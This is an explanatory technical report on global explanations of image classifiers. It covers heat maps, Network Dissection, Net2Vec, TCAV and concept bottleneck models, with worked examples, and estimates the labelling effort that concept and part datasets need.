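# Global explanations of image classifiers from concepts and parts, and the labelled data they need

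## What a global explanation of an image classifier is

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as bird species or eye diseases. Most current classifiers are neural networks. Training sets their millions of internal numbers, and a correct answer doesn't show what in the image produced it. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to find out. A local explanation describes why the model gave its output for one image. A global explanation describes what the model relies on across a class or a dataset, in terms of concepts or parts that recur from image to image. Concepts are visual properties, such as "striped", and parts are pieces of an object, such as "beak" or "wheel". To count concepts or parts across thousands of images, a person or a program must name them and find them in each image. That usually requires labels,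 which are annotations that people add by hand.

Accuracy on test images is a poor substitute for a global explanation. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, describe a network trained to detect lipstick in photographs of faces. Masking the mouth or pasting in a different one barely changed the network's score, because the score depended on other facial features that tended to appear with lipstick in the training photographs. If those features also tend to appear with lipstick in the test photographs, test accuracy will not expose the problem.

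### From pixels to class scores

An image enters the network as a grid of colour values and passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the output of the layer before it. In a convolutional network, a layer slides many small filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map. The top left number in a feature map corresponds to the top left of the image. The numbers at one position across all of a layer's feature maps form a list called a feature vector, which describes that spot in the image.

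Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, write the whole classifier as $\hat{y} = g(f(x))$, where $f$ extracts features from the image $x$ and the head $g$ turns them into a prediction. A common and very simple head averages each feature map and takes a weighted sum. If $A_k(p)$ is the activation of feature map $k$ at position $p$, and there are $N$ positions, then the score for class $c$ is

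$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_p A_k(p)$$

where training has fixed the weights $w_{c,k}$ and the constant $b_c$. A last step converts the scores into probabilities.

A feature map does not necessarily correspond to a single part, because, as Zhang and Zhu note, one filter often responds to both the head and the tail of an animal. Some feature maps do stand for something with a name, and this is more likely in later layers. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a method for locating concepts in a network, detected "car" only weakly in early layers, although its concept maps from those layers showed finer detail.

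Three further tools come up constantly. Cosine similarity measures how alike two feature vectors $u$ and $v$ are by the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The vectors (1, 2) and (10, 20) have similarity 1, so a faint and a strong version of the same pattern count as identical. A segmentation mask is a grid the size of the image, with a 1 at every pixel of an object, part or concept and a 0 everywhere else. A superpixel is a small group of adjacent pixels of similar colour. An algorithm computes superpixels without any labels, so they take little effort to produce but have no names. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, cut bird and car photographs into superpixels with SLIC,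 a standard algorithm, and use cosine similarity to match spots in one photograph with spots in another.

### Heat maps, and why they do not add up

The usual local explanation of an image classifier is a heat map (also called a saliency or attribution map), which gives every pixel or region a number for its influence on the score. With the simple head above, the heat map falls out of the formula. Swapping the two sums shows that the score is the constant $b_c$ plus the average over all positions of

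$$H_c(p) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\,A_k(p)$$

so $H_c(p)$ is the contribution of position $p$. Grad-CAM, probably the best-known method, extends the idea to networks with other heads. It replaces the weights with gradients, which measure how much the class score would change if the feature map changed slightly, and discards negative values. Other methods cover up regions of the image and record how far the score drops.

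Four photographs of the Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker, illustrate the problem of identity across images. The bird faces left in the first and right in the second. In the third it clings to a trunk with its head near the top edge, and in the fourth it is a small shape in a corner. In this example, each photograph's heat map has one bright region, which lies on the beak. Each map is a good local explanation, but adding them together pixel by pixel gives four faint smudges. To conclude that the beak mattered in all four photographs, someone has to decide that the bright regions show the same thing, because a heat map contains only positions and strengths.

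A second gap in heat maps is that they don't show what about a region mattered to the network. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues computed a map for a real flicker photograph and found the bird's head most relevant, in particular the black eye and a red stripe. The map didn't show whether colour or shape had mattered. They also observed that such maps almost always point to the head or upper body, whatever the species. *CRAFT* (2022) describes the problem as showing "where" without "what", and *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) repeats this criticism. Labelling the bright region "head" therefore identifies the part but may explain very little about how the network tells a flicker from any other bird.

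One could try to skip the naming and let an algorithm group similar heat maps. A method called Spectral Relevance Analysis does this. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, object that the grouping follows position. A watermark that sits in a different corner from photograph to photograph would probably end up as several separate patterns, one per corner. That is an argument and not a measurement, but it follows fairly directly from what the algorithm compares. Their own remedy is to bring in named masks. For a segment with mask $M$ and a heat map $H$, they compute the average heat inside the mask,

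$$\bar{a} = \frac{\sum_p M(p)\,H(p)}{\sum_p M(p)}$$

and this number, unlike a pixel position, is comparable across images, because "eyes" in one row of a table and "eyes" in another refer to the same thing.

To test what naming the segments adds, Hinns and Martens stamped watermarks into random corners of zebra photographs and trained networks to separate zebras from horses, varying the share of zebra photographs that carried the stamp. The watermark stood out clearly in their tables once about 15% of the zebra photographs had one. Accuracy was a much weaker sign of the problem. At 25%, the networks' accuracy on clean and on stamped test images still differed by only 3.6%. However, Hinns and Martens had themselves put "watermark" on the list of twelve segment names. Someone who did not suspect a watermark would have had to rely on the segmentation model to propose it.

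Concepts, parts and correspondence are different ways to identify the same thing across images. A concept can be a direction in a layer's activations, learned from example images (a concept activation vector). Images whose activations lie far along that direction count as showing the same thing. A part comes with a name and a mask. Correspondence matches a point on one object with the equivalent point on another, such as the tips of two birds' beaks, so a name given to one point can be applied to the other.

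### How wide "global" is

Papers differ on what counts as a global explanation. Wan and colleagues reserve "global" for explanations of the entire model and call an explanation of one class "semi-local". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is stricter and requires a global explanation to be valid over the complete input space. Rathore and Tadepalli, however, use "global" for rules that explain single classes. *GLARE* (2026) also uses it for single classes, in a system that answers plain-language questions about formulas listing the important combinations of objects for each class. This report uses the wider sense, which is more practical because people mostly ask about classes ("what does it use to recognise a stork?").

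Local and global explanations complement each other. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), which summarizes several years of work at Oregon State University, describes how the team began with global explanations but returned to single images after concluding that a global explanation cannot be credible without solid local ones. Combining thousands of heat maps does not remove the errors in them.

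### When the explanation is made, and what it needs to see

Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, classify methods along three axes and stress that a method's position on one does not determine its position on the others. One axis is scope, which can be local or global. Another separates post hoc methods, which explain a network after it has been trained, from intrinsic methods, in which the explanation is part of the computation. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) calls intrinsic methods "ante-hoc". A concept bottleneck model is intrinsic because it predicts named concepts and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Wan and colleagues note that post hoc methods leave the network unchanged, but run separately from the prediction and may misdescribe it. They add that intrinsic methods avoid this separation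 but may lose some accuracy.

Explanation methods also differ in how much access to the network they need. Grad-CAM needs gradients and feature maps, and concept activation vectors need activations. Covering up regions of the image needs only the network's outputs, so it works on a commercial product whose internals are secret. However, Innani and colleagues mention that this can take thousands of runs of the network for a single microscope slide, and a blanked-out patch does not look like any real tissue, which distorts the result.

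Global explanations can be built with access only to a classifier's outputs. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) builds class-level descriptions from output probabilities. An image generator draws a picture from a short text prompt, the classifier scores the picture for the chosen class, and a pair of language-model agents rewrites the prompt depending on whether the score is rising and how far it has to go. After many rounds, the method returns the words that went with the highest scores. It uses no photographs or labels, and its reported results are competitive with those of methods that have full access. However, the words describe what raises a class score in synthetic pictures. Measuring how often each one matters in real photographs still requires finding what it describes in those photographs.

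### Not the same as a surrogate

A surrogate is a simpler model trained to imitate the classifier, so that people can read it instead of the classifier. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists surrogates among post hoc global methods. Wan and colleagues give an example for images called ELUDE, which trains a linear classifier on concept labels to reproduce a network's predictions. A surrogate must return a prediction for every image, and anyone can score it by how often its predictions match the classifier's.

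Many global explanations cannot be used to predict the network's output for a new image, and are not meant to be. Rathore and Tadepalli's rules list the parts that are enough to keep the network's score for the correct class high, such as head, wing and beak for some bee-eater photographs. Rathore and Tadepalli state that the rules are "not surrogate models", because the same rule may hold for several classes. An albatross also has a head, a wing and a beak, so nobody could work out from this rule and a new photograph which bird the network will name.

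This is a weakness for prediction, but a surrogate's agreement with the network is also weaker evidence of a correct explanation than it seems. In the lipstick example, a surrogate built on the concept "painted lips" could match the network's answers on nearly every ordinary photograph, because lipstick and the features the network really used tend to occur together. The surrogate would still be wrong about the reason for all of those answers.

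### A hard case: averaging heat maps

If heat maps of birds do not add up, is an average heat map ever a global explanation? Engelmann, Storkey and Bernabeu (2021), in *Global explainability in aligned image modalities*, make the case that it can be. They worked with wide-angle photographs of the retina, in which a given pixel shows roughly the same place in every eye, and trained a network to detect three diseases. For each disease $l$ they averaged the Grad-CAM maps $E_i^l$ of the $n$ images that truly showed it, weighting each map by the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the network gave the disease:

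$$E^l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{p}_i\,E_i^l$$

The glaucoma average was concentrated on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye and glaucoma causes damage. The average for retinal detachment lay mostly in the upper right of the retina, where detachments are more common. The three averages were then merged into one map, and the same low-ranked pixels were erased from every test image. Erasing half of each image hardly reduced performance. For glaucoma, the top 5% of pixels alone kept the area under the curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect performance) above 0.8.

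This is a global explanation by the definition above because it covers a class and uses the same map for every image to show which regions the network depends on. Nobody had to outline the optic disc in thousands of photographs, because its pixel coordinates identified it. The explanation is still limited. Engelmann and colleagues point out that the average can be nearly the same whether importance is spread evenly over a region in every image or concentrated at a different spot in that region in each one.

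Averaging heat maps also fails when the object's position varies between photographs. Right eyes are mirror images of left eyes, so Engelmann and colleagues flipped them before averaging. Without flipping, the average photograph showed two optic discs, and an average heat map would show the same doubling. Averaging would work far less well for birds, which turn, fly and sit at any distance from the camera. The mean of a thousand heat maps for flickers would mostly show where photographers tend to place a bird in the frame. Cropping each photograph to the bird, which Engelmann and colleagues suggest for unaligned images in general, would correct for size and position but not pose. Flipping the left-facing birds would help with pose, but someone would first have to identify which end of each bird is the head. Even for retinas, Engelmann and colleagues had to know which eye each photograph showed.

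## Concepts defined by labelled example images

A beak appears at different pixel coordinates in different photographs, so people identify it by labelling examples. They outline the beak's pixels or sort whole photographs into those that show a beak and those that don't. The concept is then whatever the labels pick out. A program can compare these labels directly with a network's activations, but the labels may pick out more than their name suggests. For example, if every photograph labelled "striped" shows an animal, the labels define "striped animal" just as well as "striped".

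### Naming single units

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tried to name the units of a network one at a time. A unit is one filter together with the feature map it produces. For labels they assembled Broden, a collection of images with annotations for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Their procedure for a unit $k$ and a concept $j$ has four steps:

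1. Run all the images through the network and find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its image $x$ and mark the pixels where the activation reaches $T_k$. This gives a mask $M_k(x)$.
3. Compare $M_k(x)$ with the concept's own mask $L_j(x)$ by dividing the area that the two share by the area that they cover together (intersection over union, or IoU):

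$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,j} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_j(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_j(x)|}$$

4. If the result exceeds 0.04, count the unit as a detector for the concept. If several concepts pass, keep the one with the highest score.

The sums run over all images that have labels of the concept's category, so each pair of unit and concept gets one IoU for the whole dataset. Suppose a unit's masks cover 10,000 pixels, the beak masks cover 6,000, and the two share 1,200. Together they cover 10,000 + 6,000 − 1,200 = 14,800 pixels, so the IoU is 1,200 / 14,800 = 0.081 and the unit gets the label "beak". If the wing masks cover 40,000 pixels and share 1,500 with the unit, the IoU for "wing" is 1,500 / 48,500 = 0.031, which is too low for the unit to get that label, even though the shared area is larger.

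The cut-off is lenient. In this example, 88% of the pixels the unit marks are not on a beak. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared. They also had human raters check the labels on AlexNet, an early convolutional network. For units in its last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, because Broden had too few names for simple patterns. A unit that responds to something outside Broden gets a low score or a misleading name. For example, one unit that a human annotator had described as "horizontal lines" received the label "crosswalk".

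Bau and colleagues tested whether single units are special by replacing the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, produced by a rotation. Undoing the rotation at the entrance to the next layer leaves every prediction unchanged, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Single units therefore match nameable concepts far more often than arbitrary mixtures do. The experiment also shows that a network can keep all the information it needs about a concept without having a unit for it.

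### Concepts spread over several units

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, dropped the requirement that a concept have its own unit. They kept the thresholds but learned a weight $w_k$ for every unit in a layer, and predicted the concept's mask from the weighted sum

$$M(x) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\right)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 at positions where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Network Dissection is roughly the special case in which one weight is 1 and all others are 0.

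In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the weighted combination of units did at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7% of concepts at outlining the concept, and for 88.1% at detecting whether an image contained it. Outlining worked best with about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Units also helped represent several concepts at once, such as one that responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. A shortage of labels partly explains why a single unit sometimes did better. Of the 133 concepts that a single unit detected better than the combination, 103 had at most 20 positive training images.

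The learned weights turn a concept into a vector, which makes it comparable with other vectors in the network. Zhou, Sun, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, compared concept vectors with the weights of a class. In the simple head described earlier, the score of class $c$ is $s_c = b_c + w_c \cdot a$, where $a$ lists the averages of the feature maps and $w_c$ lists the class's weights. Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each of 660 objects and parts to predict, from the feature vector at one position, whether the concept was there. After rescaling, each classifier's weights gave a concept vector $q_j$. They then wrote the class weights as a sum of concept vectors plus a residual $r$, which splits the score in the same way:

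$$w_c = \sum_j \alpha_j q_j + r, \qquad s_c = b_c + \sum_j \alpha_j\,(q_j \cdot a) + r \cdot a$$

An algorithm adds concepts one at a time, each time choosing the one that shrinks the residual most while keeping every coefficient $\alpha_j$ positive. The coefficients are kept positive because a negative one would mean something like "not a sofa", which is harder to understand than "bed". Suppose there are only two feature maps, the class "bedroom" has weights (3, 4), and the concept "bed" has the vector (1, 0). Then $\alpha$ is 3 and the residual is (0, 4). A photograph with averages (2, 1) scores 10, with 6 coming from "bed" and 4 from the residual. Because $a$ is an average over positions, each concept's contribution can also be computed at every position and shown as a heat map.

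The decomposition exposed some odd evidence, such as the concept "airplane" contributing to a network's correct answer "crosswalk" for one photograph. However, for a ResNet50 network that classified scenes, the residual averaged 65.9%, so the labelled concepts did not account for most of what determined the class scores. Zhou and colleagues warn that the residual may not approach zero even with a vast list of concepts, because a network may rely on features for which people have no concept.

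### TCAV: how a concept direction affects a class

Broden's masks are laborious to draw. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which needs only a set of images that show the concept. In one of their tests, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough. According to *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), TCAV and Interpretable Basis Decomposition find concept vectors in the same way, but TCAV works at any layer and measures how important a concept is to a class.

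To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", an analyst runs striped images and random images through the network and records their activations in one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups. Its boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations, and the vector $v$ perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards the striped images, is the concept activation vector. Next, the analyst takes photographs of zebras and computes for each photograph $x$ the sensitivity

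$$S(x) = \nabla s_c(x) \cdot v$$

where the gradient $\nabla s_c(x)$ lists how fast the zebra score rises with each activation in the layer. $S(x)$ is therefore the rate at which the score changes when the activations move a tiny step in the "striped" direction. With $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a gradient of (2, −1), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. For a photograph with gradient (1, −2) it is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity:

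$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_c : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_c|}$$

If 84 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.84. Only the sign counts, so a photograph with a sensitivity of 0.001 adds as much as one with a sensitivity of 5.

Any set of images produces a vector, even if the images have nothing in common. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, and reversing a direction turns a score of 0.84 into 0.16, so random directions should average about 0.5. Kim and colleagues relearn the concept vector, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time, and run a t-test on whether the mean score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes the test as a comparison with the scores of random vectors, which is nearly equivalent.

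If the 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error of their mean is $0.30/\sqrt{500} = 0.013$. A mean of 0.52 is 1.5 standard errors from 0.5 and fails the test. A mean of 0.54 is 3 standard errors away and passes, which means that the effect is stable even though it is very weak.

The choice of layer also affects what a score can mean. With the simple head, the class score is a fixed weighted sum of the activations at the last convolutional layer, so its gradient there is the same for every image. $S(x)$ is then the same for every zebra, and a single run can only return 0 or 1. An average of 0.84 over many runs at that layer would measure how often the learned vectors agreed with one another, not differences between zebras.

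Kim and colleagues checked TCAV against a known answer by printing captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, varying how often a random word replaced the correct caption, and tested them on photographs without captions. Accuracy on cabs stayed high, so the networks had relied on the picture to recognise cabs, and the TCAV score for the picture was also high. For cucumbers, accuracy and the picture's TCAV score rose together as the captions became less reliable. The agreement is encouraging, but a printed word and a photograph are much easier to separate than most pairs of concepts.

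In a network that graded diabetic eye disease, TCAV found that aneurysms mattered for the grade "mild", although doctors associate them with a higher grade. The network did often grade mild cases too high. The doctor who reviewed this said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight for that grade, but TCAV provides no way to do this.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model does let people intervene, at least on the concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the classifier into a network $e$ that predicts a list of concept values from the image and a predictor $h$ that sees only those values:

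$$\hat{c} = e(x), \qquad \hat{y} = h(\hat{c})$$

Any standard network can take this form if its designers resize one layer to hold one number per concept and train those numbers to match concept labels. Koh and colleagues tried this on 11,788 bird photographs with 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and on 36,369 knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. They compared three ways of training with a standard network that had no concept labels:

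| Training | What the final predictor learns from | Error on 200 bird species | Error in arthritis grade (scale 0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true concept labels | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | predictions of an already trained concept network | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | predictions of a concept network trained at the same time | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard | no concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

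The arthritis errors are root mean square errors. The bottleneck did not increase the error on knees, but it increased the error on birds by two to seven percentage points. Joint training minimises the class error plus $\lambda$ times the concept error, so a small $\lambda$ lets the concept values differ more from their labels if that improves the final prediction.

A person can correct a concept by overwriting its value and running $h$ again. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the x-ray can set "bone spur" to zero and get a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with existing labels. On the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird results assume that the expert never misjudges an attribute, so real corrections would probably help less.

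Training on concepts can also make a classifier less dependent on the background. In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of scenery for training and shuffled the pairings for testing. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, and the joint bottleneck misclassified 48.2%. Many species share an attribute such as "black wing", so the attribute appeared against many kinds of scenery and was only weakly associated with any one of them.

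### Decodable, influential, used

Results from these methods are often summarized as "the network has learned the concept". This can mean any of three things, each of which can be true without the next: that a classifier can decode the concept from the activations, that the output is sensitive to the concept's direction, or that the network uses the concept to reach its answer.

Sometimes the decoding itself fails. When Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict bird attributes from the standard network's activations, the average error was 9%, compared with 3% in the bottleneck models. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined an explanation of "bathroom" in terms of toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and found every one of these harder to predict than "bathroom" itself. This casts doubt on the idea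 that the network recognises a toilet and then infers a bathroom, but doesn't refute it, because they measured the difficulty of the concepts on features from a different network.

A concept can be decoded successfully and still have no influence on the score. A toy version of the lipstick detector that Zhang and Zhu described has two activations. The first, $a_1$, responds to other facial features that tend to accompany lipstick, and the second, $a_2$, responds to painted lips. The score is $3a_1$. A classifier that uses $a_2$ detects painted lips without error, and its vector is (0, 1). The gradient of the score is (3, 0), so the sensitivity to painted lips is 0 for every photograph. Network Dissection and Net2Vec would both correctly report that this network represents painted lips, although the score does not depend on $a_2$.

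Now suppose an analyst collects ordinary photographs of people wearing lipstick. Both activations are 1 in these photographs and 0 in the random images. The natural dividing direction is (0.71, 0.71), and the sensitivity is 3 × 0.71 = 2.1 for every face. The TCAV score for "painted lips" is 1.0, and it passes the significance test because it does not depend on which random images the analyst uses. Yet changing the lips alone would not change the classifier's score, because the sensitivity comes from the features that accompany lipstick.

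Sensitivity can also be zero for a concept that the network uses. If the zebra score rises with the amount of striping but levels off once an image has many stripes, an image of a boldly striped zebra has zero sensitivity to stripes and does not count towards the TCAV score, even though erasing the stripes would lower the zebra score.

Showing that a network uses a concept requires changing that concept alone and observing how the output changes. Koh and colleagues regard the difficulty of doing this as an important limitation of explaining a network after training. Even if a combination of units predicts "narrow joint space" well, it is unclear how to alter the activations so that only this concept changes. In a bottleneck model, a user can change the value of one concept directly, and the final predictor receives only the concept values as input.

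A concept value may not represent the concept it is named after. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model on knee X-rays with a very small $\lambda$, replacing its concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error. The final predictor had been using values that no longer quite matched the named concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested models with only one concept in the bottleneck. Independent and sequential models did about as well as a predictor that received the concept's true value, because their training, unlike joint training, does not reward the concept network for encoding the class.

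A value between 0 and 1 can carry such extra information. For example, a network could output 0.91 for a black wing on a crow and 0.97 for a black wing on a blackbird, and the predictor could learn to tell the species apart from that difference. Rounding every value to 0 or 1 prevents this leakage but lowers accuracy, according to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023).

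Rounding does not fix problems in the labels themselves. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the noisy bird attributes by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". A network could then predict all 112 attributes correctly by recognising the species, without using the wings at all.

### Faults of concept vectors, and repairs

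Most concept-based methods represent a concept as a vector, and work such as *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) still assumes that networks encode concepts as directions. Nicolson and colleagues examined three ways these vectors mislead. For some tests, they built Elements, a set of artificial images of coloured and textured shapes in which they controlled how concepts and classes were related.

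One fault is that vectors for the same concept are not consistent across layers. Let $f$ be the computation from an earlier layer to a later one, and let $a$ be an image's activations at the earlier layer. The vectors $v$ and $v'$ from the two layers are consistent if $f(a + v) = f(a) + v'$ for every image. Many networks set negative values to zero between layers, which breaks this condition. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the result by 1, while adding 1 to an activation of −3 changes nothing, so no single $v'$ fits both images. A "striped" score at one layer therefore does not apply to another, and Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing vectors for several layers.

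Concept vectors also become entangled with related concepts, as in the lipstick example. Kim and colleagues unintentionally provided a real case when they used a vector learned from pictures of chief executives to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, presumably because executives wear suits and ties. Nicolson and colleagues re-examined a published use of TCAV in skin cancer diagnosis and found that entanglement had made the explanation uninterpretable. They advise measuring the similarity between concept vectors and comparing it with the relationships one would expect. Kim and colleagues regard some overlap as natural and suggest training "striped" against dotted and meshed images instead of random ones. This removes what the textures have in common, but the score then describes stripes only in relation to dots and meshes.

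The third fault is that the vector can depend on where the concept appears in the example images. TCAV joins all the feature maps of a layer into one long list, with separate entries for each position. If the example images mostly have stripes on the left, the vector can come to mean "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues use this to test whether a classifier treats stripes the same way wherever they appear, by learning separate vectors for different positions.

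*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) lists several proposed improvements to these vectors. Concept activation regions replace the flat boundary with a curved one, for concepts that no flat surface can separate. Another proposal adds small disturbances to the concept images during training to make the vector more stable. Pattern-based vectors, which Pahde and colleagues introduced in 2025, use the direction that best correlates with how strongly the concept is present, rather than the one that best separates two sets of images.

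The separating direction can give a sensitivity with the wrong sign. Suppose one activation equals the concept plus some noise, and a second equals the same noise alone. The best separating direction is (1, −1), because subtracting the second activation cancels the noise. The pattern-based direction is (1, 0), because the concept raises only the first activation. For a class score with gradient (1, 2), the separating direction gives a sensitivity of 1 − 2 = −1 and the pattern-based direction gives +1. The positive sign is correct, because strengthening the concept raises the score.

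Pattern-based vectors would not solve the problem in the lipstick example. Other facial features correlate with lipstick in those photographs, so they would still enter the vector. To separate them from lipstick, someone has to find and label photographs of people who wear lipstick but lack those features, and of people who have the features but wear no lipstick.

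## How many labels a set of concepts needs, and which images they come from

Finding photographs of people who wear lipstick but lack the features that usually accompany it takes time, and it repairs only one concept. The total labelling work behind an explanation is its annotation burden. It depends on the number of concepts, the number of examples of each, the kind of label, the expertise that annotators need, and how often the work has to start again for a new domain. Within one domain, the annotators' time is roughly

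$$T = \sum_{j=1}^{K} n_j\,r_j\,t_j$$

where $K$ is the number of concepts, $n_j$ is the number of labelled examples of concept $j$, $t_j$ is the time that one label takes, and $r_j$ is the number of people who label or check each example. Expertise raises the price of an hour. A move from birds to knee x-rays starts the sum again, because beak labels are no help in finding bone spurs.

### Tags, points, boxes and masks

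An image tag records only that a concept appears somewhere in the picture. A keypoint marks one spot, such as the tip of a beak. A box encloses a region, and a mask marks every pixel that belongs to the concept.

Tagging images with concepts is fast. In a user study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, crowd workers took a median of 46.2 seconds to decide which of 32 concepts a photograph showed and to guess the classifier's prediction, or about 1.4 seconds per concept. However, they noticed only 57% of the concepts that were present, so reliable tags would need more than one person per image.

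Kovashka, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016) report in *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* that drawing an accurate box costs several times as much as checking one, so having one person draw and a few others check is cheaper than having two people draw independently. Tags can be collected in a similar way, with a search engine proposing pictures of violins and people only confirming them. But telling a violin from a viola may take specialist knowledge, and annotators need training and a test before they label such fine distinctions.

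Masks of parts take much more work, partly because the boundary between parts such as an animal's head and body is inexact. He, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *PartImageNet*, gave each group of similar objects to one team of annotators, who could agree on such boundaries. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, had a single person annotate all 100 images of a class.

### The main labelled collections

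Several labelled collections are public, so few people have to label every image themselves. The figures below for ADE20K and PASCAL-Part come from a comparison in *PACO* (Ramanathan, Kalia and colleagues, 2023), which also introduced the PACO collection.

| Collection | Images | Concepts | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden | from four older datasets | 1,197 | masks, and whole-image labels for scenes and textures |
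| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 11,788 | 112 attributes in common use | attribute tags, keypoints for parts |
| ADE20K | 12,600 with part masks | 476 object parts | 193,200 part masks |
| PASCAL-Part | 19,000 | 193 parts of 20 object classes | 363,500 part masks |
| PartImageNet | 24,095 | 609 parts of 158 classes | 111,960 part masks |
| PACO | 76,700 | 456 parts of 75 classes | 641,400 part masks |
| PartImageNet++ | 100,000 | about 3,300 parts of 1,000 classes | 406,364 part masks |

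The datasets have more parts than part names. Ramanathan and colleagues treat a dog's leg and a chair's leg as different concepts because they look very different, so their 200 part names became 456 parts. By their count, the 609 parts in PartImageNet come from only 13 names. Its names for bird parts are head, body, wing, foot and tail, so an explanation built on these labels cannot include beaks, even if the network relies on them. Li and colleagues chose their parts by consulting the Wikidata knowledge base and asking volunteers which parts mattered for recognising an object. Based on the volunteers' answers, they labelled the ram's horn separately, whereas He and colleagues had counted it as part of the head.

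The labels are also spread unevenly, which the totals don't show. PACO has more than 6,500 masks for book covers and fewer than five for the logos on fans. *PARTONOMY* (2025), which adds newly drawn masks to PASCAL-Part, PartImageNet and PACO, drops any part with fewer than five annotations. Wenkmann and Garreau give an average of about 50 examples per concept for Broden.

Li and colleagues tried using VLPart, a segmentation model trained on several of these part collections, to label the parts of new kinds of object, and found that it gave sensible names only to parts it had been trained on. The Segment Anything Model, a general segmentation model, traced some parts well but didn't name them, and it had trouble with a camel, whose parts have no clear edges. The evidence is example pictures rather than measurements, and both models date from 2023, so newer ones may do better.

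### A budget for bird parts

Li and colleagues also reported that fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours on the labelling. Ninety of the 1,000 classes had already been labelled in PartImageNet, so those hours covered 91,000 images, or 5.3 minutes per image. They apparently exclude the work of five inspectors and ten volunteers.

At this rate, part masks for all 11,788 photographs in CUB-200-2011 would take about 1,040 hours, or half a year of full-time work for one person. Ramaswamy and colleagues paid the crowd workers in their user study 12 dollars an hour. At that wage, the masks would cost about 12,400 dollars. Medical images would need specialists, and if they charged 120 dollars an hour, masks for the same number of images would cost 124,000 dollars.

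Concept vectors need far less labelling. Sixty tagged examples for each of the 112 bird attributes make 6,720 tags. Workers in the same user study took about 2.2 seconds per concept when they judged only eight concepts per photograph. At that rate, confirming the tags would take about four hours.

That estimate assumes someone has already found images likely to show the concept. When a concept is rare, annotators spend most of their time looking at images that don't show it. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, dogs appear in 12.0% of the images in Pascal, the collection of everyday photographs used in PASCAL-Part, but in only 0.5% of those in ADE20K. Someone browsing at random would have to look through about 500 Pascal images or 12,000 ADE20K images to find 60 with dogs.

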